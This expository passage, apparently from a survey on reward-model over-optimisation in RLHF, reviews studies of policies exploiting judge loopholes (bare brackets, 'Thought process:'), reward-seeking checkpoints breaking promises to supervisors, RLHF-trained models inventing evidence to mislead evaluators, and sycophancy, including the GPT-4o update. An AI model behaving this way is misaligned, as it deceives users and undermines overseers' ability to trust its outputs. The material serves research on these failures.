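The first row shows how RewardBench built its maths questions. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often tell them apart without checking the maths. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct and wrong answers that are as similar as possible apart from correctness. They also recommend comparing several answers to each problem and collecting them from many language models, since restyling a single answer adds little variety.

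They warn against choosing a benchmark only because it tracks γ closely. One design explained about 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. With just 14 reward models, that difference could be due to chance. The recommended design also did better than two existing benchmarks on code and safety, though its link with safety results was not statistically significant by the same measure.

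### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly always picks the best one. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accurate reward model can be poor for training if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to generate.

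They measure this with *reward variance*, the average squared difference between a response's score and the policy's average score on the same prompt. They prove that the training time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds for both true quality and the proxy reward, however accurate the reward model is.

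A small example with invented numbers shows why. A policy gives each of three responses a third of the time, so its expected true quality is 0.5:

| Response | True quality | Score from reward model 1 | Score from reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

Reward model 1 ranks every pair correctly and has a reward variance of about 0.0003. Reward model 2 wrongly ranks B below C and has a reward variance of about 0.13.

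In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each step multiplies a response's probability by *e* to the power of

$$\text{step size}\times\text{probability}\times(\text{score}-\text{average score})$$

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With a step size of 3, the exponents under reward model 1 are 0.02, 0 and −0.02. The new probabilities are 0.340, 0.333 and 0.327, and expected quality rises from 0.5 to 0.507. Under reward model 2 the exponents are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, the probabilities become 0.514, 0.231 and 0.255, and quality rises to 0.629. The policy would need about 20 steps with reward model 1 to do as well.

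Multiplying all of reward model 1's scores by 25 would fix the problem in this example, but rescaling doesn't always help. A reward model can have a wide range of scores overall, perhaps because it scores gibberish very low, and still barely separate a particular policy's responses. The same reward model might separate another policy's responses well. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can therefore depend on the starting policy.

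GRPO should reduce the problem, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. In the example, one step of the same size would then bring quality to 0.83 with reward model 1 and 0.85 with reward model 2. But the division also magnifies small errors in the scores. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO in practice.

The main experiment trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong public reward model to define true quality. One proxy was made by squeezing this model's scores closer together without changing their order, which kept it perfectly accurate but gave it a reward variance of only 0.11. Another proxy, trained on comparisons of the policy's own responses, ranked only 66% of such pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. True quality rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate proxy than with the less accurate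 ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one imperfect proxy improved true quality more than training on true quality directly.

After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only a handful of reward models, and the negative one is partly due to including the artificial, perfectly accurate proxy.

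Accuracy matters more as training continues. True quality levelled off sooner with imperfect proxies, and sometimes fell. Reward models that were accurate on standard data but not on the policy's own responses tended to cause reward hacking. High reward variance makes training faster, but it may not improve true quality.

Some ranking errors do little harm. In the example, reward model 2 confuses B with C, but the policy still learns to prefer A. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes accuracy measures that account for how much damage each error would do in training. These measures usually predict the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy, though the link can still be weak.

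### Exposure

These methods rate a reward model as a whole. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tries to predict which error a policy will exploit first. It studies language-model judges that compare an answer to a maths problem with the correct answer, then accept or reject it. These judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of an opening curly bracket or the words "Thought process:".

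A policy can learn to exploit such an error only if it sometimes writes the flawed answer and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get a pattern's *exposure*. Their training used 256 responses per step, so the expected number of rewards per step is

$$\text{exposure}=256\times\text{rate of production}\times\text{rate of wrongful acceptance}$$

Suppose a policy produces 256 responses per step. In 2% of them it merely claims that an advanced method has confirmed the answer, and the judge accepts 61% of these. In another 1% it claims that a theorem proves the answer, and the judge accepts 90% of those. The first pattern earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewards per step, and the second earns 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second as more dangerous because the judge accepts it more often, but the policy gets more rewards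 from the first, so it should learn that one sooner.

### Planting the flaws

Lyu and colleagues chose 14 kinds of flawed answer that earlier researchers had found to fool judges. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced them in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, too few for a short training run to reinforce. So the researchers taught the policy these patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by flawed ones.

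They divided the patterns into three groups and planted each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, depending on its group. They made two more versions of the policy, rotating the groups so that each pattern appeared once at every rate. This let them change how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it. After fine-tuning, they sampled each policy to measure how often it produced each pattern, and tested the judges on 471 problems. They recorded their predictions before reinforcement learning began.

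The 36 main runs used GRPO for 300 steps, with no KL penalty and the judge's verdict as the only reward. Of these, 24 used four judges, each with three seeded policies on hard problems and three on easy ones. Nine more runs, all on hard problems, used three judges that the researchers had set aside to test whether the method carried over. The other three runs used a policy with no planted patterns. A separate program checked the answers to show when the judge was wrong, but it did not affect training. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

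Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. This was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six runs, and the one the policy had produced most often in only two. In five runs, it was neither.

A stricter test planted only two patterns at a time, making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. One was more common and the other more acceptable to the judge, so exposure disagreed with one of the simpler predictions. In four more runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after discovering it, and predicted which pattern would come next. The table shows how often each method named the first pattern exploited:

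| Runs with exploitation | Highest exposure | Most often accepted | Most often produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two planted patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Lyu and colleagues chose the last ten runs so that the methods would disagree, so those rows don't show how well the simpler methods work in general. Acceptance alone was quite good at a different task, distinguishing patterns that were exploited at any point from those that never were. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, it ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure.

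Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin, because doubling it about halved the number of steps beforehand. In the runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began somewhat earlier than predicted but always within the range the researchers had recorded. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 seeded runs on hard problems that had a pattern with an exposure of at least 1.92, and in none of the other eight. The cutoff came partly from these runs, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a general safety limit.

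A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Researchers had fine-tuned one judge from another to make it better at checking answers, and it was more accurate on ordinary responses (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepted the lone curly bracket on 63% of problems, while the original judge accepted it on 13%. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in only one.

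Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern later took over. Once most responses in a group use the first exploit, it earns about the average reward, so only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can gain on it. If the developer blocks the first exploit, another may also take its place. In the two main runs that the researchers repeated with the original winner blocked, exploitation of another pattern began only 10 to 20 steps later.

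### Why hard prompts are riskier

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Some patterns on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, had exposures as high as 9.4 but were not exploited.

GRPO's advantage formula helps explain this, because it gives a rewarded response a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are rewarded. Suppose the judge accepts one response in a group of eight, giving it a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354 (dividing by seven instead of eight, as this training code does), so the accepted response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.354, or about 2.5. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is the same, so each accepted response gets 0.125/0.354, or about 0.35. An exploit on a hard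 problem may be the only response in its group to earn a reward, while on an easy problem several correct answers are rewarded too.

Rejected responses have a negative advantage, so a pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group. Suppose the judge accepts a flawed pattern 61% of the time, and accepts 21% of all responses to hard problems and 64% of all responses to easy ones. The pattern then earns far more reward than a typical response on hard problems, but slightly less on easy ones, where training should make it rarer. A score that accounts for the group's average was a slightly better predictor of exploitation than exposure was.

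The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result. *SimHack* (2026) also found that the prompts and training settings matter. The same starting policy began reward hacking at quite different times under different training recipes, so an auditor who examines the policy and judge can't predict when hacking will begin without also knowing how the developer plans to train.

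Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy, on problems with whole-number answers, against a list of flaws that other researchers had published. The policy produced those flaws often enough only because Lyu and colleagues had planted them. A developer who checks the same list could miss a flaw that nobody has recorded.

Lyu and colleagues' judges also had the correct answer to compare against and gave a yes or no verdict. A reward model gives numerical scores, so it has no direct equivalent of the rate at which a judge wrongly accepts answers. A similar calculation might use how far the reward model's errors raise a response above the policy's average score, but they did not test this. Biases towards common features such as length might not need to be planted, because ordinary answers already vary in length from the start of training.

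### When a policy reasons about its grader

Measuring exposure means treating exploits as habits that an auditor can list and count before training. Some models instead reason about what will earn a high score. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, calls this *reward-seeking* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, whether the grader is a reward model, a test or a monitor. Reward hacking, by contrast, can be a simple habit, such as always skipping difficult software tests. A reward-seeking model may also behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score highly.

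The two kinds of good behaviour are hard to tell apart, so Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and other documents about the grader. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded a certain coding style while users preferred another, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. If both copies tended to write code in the style their own documents said the grader rewarded, they were putting the grader ahead of users.

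The team applied this test to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later checkpoints followed the grader over users, and over OpenAI's leadership, more often than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the results changed much less across checkpoints. So training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just to instructions in general.

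Another test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a task. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

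These results come from one training run and from beliefs that researchers implanted. The increase was also weaker or uncertain on some coding tasks. The supposed grader scored code rather than conversations, so the study doesn't show how a policy would behave with a reward model trained on people's preferences.

But if such reasoning carries over to those reward models, measuring exposure before training could give false reassurance. How often a policy produces flawed responses would depend on what it believed about the grader, and training could change that belief. The policy might also work out an exploit that never appeared in the auditor's samples.

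## What if the people giving feedback are themselves misled?

In a 2017 experiment with video clips, Christiano and colleagues tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

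The reward model had not misread the annotators. They really did prefer those clips, and they would have changed their minds if they had seen the hand from the side. Let *r* be the proxy reward, *h* a score that matches the annotators' choices exactly, and *q* the score they would give if they saw everything that mattered. Then

$$r-q=(r-h)+(h-q)$$

The *modelling gap*, *r* − *h*, is the difference between the reward model and the annotators' choices. The *judgement gap*, *h* − *q*, is the difference between those choices and what the annotators would want if fully informed. Experiments with a gold reward measure only the modelling gap.

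More comparisons and larger reward models can improve predictions of annotators' preferences, but they don't correct the annotators' mistakes. Suppose 70% of annotators choose a wrong but well-argued answer over a correct one. A reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly scores the wrong answer 0.85 points higher. With a β of 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong answer by about 4,800.

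### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF widens the judgement gap in practice. They chose two tasks with answers they could check. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test (34 on average).

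They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

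The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, which they could consult, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups earned more when they were right. No evaluator knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

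| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain that row's result.

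The evaluators did not put in less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on passages in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). After RLHF, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which pushed evaluators to rely on their own tests. Wrong programs written before RLHF typically failed the first of these tests, while some written after RLHF passed all of them.

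When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards had caused the problem. They also tried a detector based on a network's internal numbers. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the new models.

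### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, with none of the story. Because the policy usually lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward model had no story to check it against, training could improve little except persuasiveness.

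Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

They also ran the new setup with the old restrictions on the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from access to the story, while the newer model or the new instructions were enough to remove the reward hacking. They found that about a third of the programming problem descriptions had also been cut short, and that limiting each program to 384 tokens may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain the programming model.

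Wen's team replied that the missing information was deliberate, because real annotators often lack the time to check a long source. This has some merit, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read and the evaluators had three. But the paper did not mention the restrictions, and developers would normally regard them as bugs.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these models still stands. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute that ordinary RLHF produced the effect. I think the original results are best read as evidence about a narrower case, in which neither the policy nor the reward model can distinguish true claims from false ones. That case could arise in practice, for example when a chatbot summarises documents that its graders never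 open.

### How firm are the annotators' choices?

People can also misjudge answers when nobody is trying to persuade them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a psychology experiment in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice. Fifty participants picked the better of two chatbot responses and then explained why. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps.

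One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Real annotation software records the first click and doesn't swap answers, so this doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. But people who can defend either response so readily probably had only a slight preference to begin with.

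Annotators' inconsistencies are not always random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the inconsistencies leaned in one direction in two RLHF datasets. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### From preference labels to sycophancy

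Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It probably results from the judgement gap, because people tend to enjoy agreement whether or not they have earned it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five chatbots they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

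"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether preference data encourages sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model given only these features predicted people's choices correctly 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. People also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

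Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also chose the truthful response less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to false beliefs that someone else had stated, so a wish to hear their own opinions repeated can't be the whole explanation.

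Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects. One test used a question that attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet. Best-of-n sampling made the chatbot less likely to repeat the mistake, while reinforcement learning made it more likely. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training should increase sycophancy and when it should reduce it. They start from the exact solution to the training objective. Suppose a user states a false belief, and every response either agrees with it or corrects it. Let *p* be the reference policy's chance of agreeing, *m*₁ the average of exp(reward/β) across its agreeing responses, and *m*₀ the same average across its corrections. The optimal policy agrees with probability

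$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

This is higher than *p* exactly when *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀. If β is large, optimisation is weak and the condition depends only on average rewards, so sycophancy rises if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections.

Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time. Every correction scores 1. Nine-tenths of the agreeing responses score 0, but the other tenth are charming enough to score 2.

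| β | Chance of agreeing with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 58% |

Corrections score five times as high on average. Light training against the reward model makes the policy more honest, but harder training against the same reward model makes it agree most of the time.

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses to the annotators' choices. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they take the logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and data is unlimited, the average of these logarithms equals the difference in average reward. This average can be negative even when most annotators choose agreement in most pairs. For example, if 60% choose agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the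 tenth, the average is about −0.09, and the reward model gives correcting responses a slightly higher reward on average.

They then measured how often public reward models favour responses that agree with a user's false belief. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer than when the user suggested a wrong one.

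These scores predicted the effect of best-of-n sampling. Drawing more samples made the chosen response more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. The policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with PPO than before it. The experiment did not examine the human labels behind the reward models, so it is weaker evidence about where the bias comes from than about how optimisation amplifies it.

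Shapira and colleagues propose that developers who can't remove the bias from the labels subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β log(*m*₁/*m*₀), or 0.43 points in the last row of the table. They did not train a policy with this penalty. Applying it also requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's errors.

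### Other routes to sycophancy

Later work suggests that biased labels only partly explain sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. They measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after training on preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that doesn't use a separate reward model.

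The pairs contained no obvious sycophancy. Only 4% were conversations of more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. But in about half of the data, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred response and a much smaller one wrote every rejected response. The large model gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, the rate at which it gave way reached 35%, and it fell to 0.6% when they reversed the labels.

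So the student seems to have learned a difference between its two teachers that no single pair revealed. No annotator had been misled, because the labels depended only on which model wrote the response. The experiments used DPO and similar methods, so they don't show whether a conventional reward model would pass on the same habit.

To find when sycophancy first appears, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from before any fine-tuning to final release, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Even the pretrained models shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and they shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. This is unsurprising, since text on the internet often agrees with the experts it quotes.

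The pattern was different when the user challenged a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every fine-tuned version gave them up more often. This change appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training then increased it in one family of models and reduced it in another. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, but the results suggest that preference labels don't cause every behaviour called sycophancy.

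*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the responses. A model may change its answer on a multiple-choice test without anyone finding that flattering. Users did find the version of ChatGPT they received in April 2025 flattering.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

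OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several separately weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses.

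In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change "may have played a part". It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so its account of what the thumbs data contributed remains a best guess.

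A new signal could have this effect without any change to the old one. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response 1 point below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the candid response scores higher overall by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the primary signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering response scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

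Before release, OpenAI's update did well on offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though others were more concerned with its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. It released the update because it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

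By Sunday, April 27, after two days of usage and feedback, OpenAI was convinced that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because, like the new reward signal, it relied largely on what users liked at the time. A modelling gap would have shown up as high scores that users disagreed with, but here users agreed with the scores. The thumbs data also came from the people who had written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from prompt writers produces more sycophantic reward models than feedback from independent annotators, because people who share a mistake in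 the prompt will reward answers that repeat it. They have not tested this conjecture, but the update is consistent with it.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. It also planned to change how it uses feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counts heavily. It did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

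### Helping annotators judge better

The white lines solved the robot hand problem because the researchers knew exactly what the annotators couldn't see. Problems with judging written answers rarely have such a simple fix, so most proposals involve giving annotators more time, more expertise or better tools.

More time should help, at least on questions that careful reading can settle. The correct answers in the reading task came from people who had no time limit. But people without a time limit also made the judgements used to train Wen and colleagues' task-specific reward model, and the policy trained with that model still misled evaluators. This result is a poor test of whether more time helps, because the reward model was never given the stories those people were judging. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, and they list the effect of skill as a question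 for future work.

Sharma and colleagues suggest having several annotators vote on each comparison. Voting helps only if annotators are right more often than not. With five independent annotators, the majority chooses the truthful response 68% of the time if each has a 60% chance of choosing it, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance. On the hardest misconceptions, a vote among non-experts could therefore make the labels worse.

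Better instructions might also help. Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that annotators' choices depend on what they believe the system can do, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. In simulations, assuming that the system would act perfectly was often a mistake. Wu suggested asking annotators to state their criteria before they choose, or checking their choices for consistency, but did not test either idea.

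The most encouraging evidence that tools help annotators comes from the Skywork reward models, whose annotators gave more useful labels when they had guidelines, search engines and AI assistants. That experiment measured benchmark scores and did not test whether the annotators could avoid being misled by a policy trained to win their approval. Wen and colleagues similarly complain that researchers have built language models that criticise answers, write test cases or debate each other in front of a human judge, but few have tested them on subtle errors that mislead people.

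AI assistants can also be misled in their own way. Wu gave 15 language models the same kind of task as the human participants, then calmly told them, falsely, that they had chosen the other response. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu described their choice accurately and pressed them to change it, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

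## Why does over-optimisation happen, and is it inevitable?

Over-optimisation happens mainly because training moves the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from, and favours the ones the reward model overrates. Lambert's textbook calls this unavoidable, but no theorem so far proves that quality must decline in ordinary RLHF. The theorems that prove a decline assume an optimiser that always reaches the maximum. Those that fit language models more closely prove only that a decline is possible.

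### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the statistical link between a goal and a proxy for it.

A *regressional* effect occurs because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Taller players may be better on average, but the tallest candidates will usually be less exceptional at basketball than in height.

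In an *extremal* effect, selection reaches a range where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer predict storm damage well.

*Causal* effects occur when someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it more informative.

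*Adversarial* effects involve another agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. A policy that works out what its grader rewards, as in the reward-seeking experiments, could cause a similar problem.

### Why random error doesn't cause a decline

The regressional effect is the simplest to calculate. Let the proxy reward *r* be true quality *q* plus an error *e*:

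$$r=q+e$$

If *q* and *e* are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, their expected values are equal for any given *r*, because both contribute to *r* in the same way. These expected values add up to *r*, so each is *r*/2. A proxy gain of 2 therefore predicts a quality gain of 1.

If the variances differ, the expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid r]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\;r$$

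When the error has nine times as much variance as quality, the expected quality gain from a proxy gain of 2 is only 0.2. But the expected gain is always a positive fraction of the proxy gain, so quality keeps rising as the proxy rises. Noise of this kind can explain why quality rises less than the proxy, but not why quality falls.

Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest of the four to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for each score. The discount changes the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose quality has mean 0 and variance 1, and one response scores 2 with an error variance of 3, while another scores 1 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected qualities are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the response with the lower score is the better choice. The ideal proxy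 in Aouad and colleagues' proof already includes this correction, but a conventional reward model's score does not.

### Outside the range of the data

Extremal effects can make quality fall even when the reward model looks nearly perfect on ordinary responses. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a learned formula may leave out terms that are too small to notice in the data but become large outside it.

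Let *x* be the amount of detail in a response, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Suppose true quality is *x* − 0.1*x*², because too much detail makes an answer hard to use, but the reward model has learned only the first term, so its score is *x*. If *x* follows a bell curve under the reference policy, the score has a correlation of 0.99 with true quality. The reward model ranks two responses wrongly only when their values of *x* add up to more than 10, which happens in fewer than one pair in a trillion, so no held-out test would find the error.

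The optimal policy under a KL penalty moves the whole bell curve to the right. Moving it by *s* standard deviations costs *s*²/2 nats and changes average quality by *s* − 0.1*s*²:

| Shift in detail (*s*) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 24.5 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

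At 50 nats, the reward model ranks almost every pair of the policy's responses the wrong way round. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the last column equals *d*(1.41 − 0.2*d*), which has the same form as Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling. One small missing term is therefore enough to produce the shape of their curves, though this doesn't prove that their curves arose this way.

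Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study the same problem in general terms in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They compare a reward model's average error on its data with *regret*, which is how far the policy trained on that model falls short of the best possible policy. They prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But they prove that for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret, and that similar problems remain when developers penalise movement away from a reference policy.

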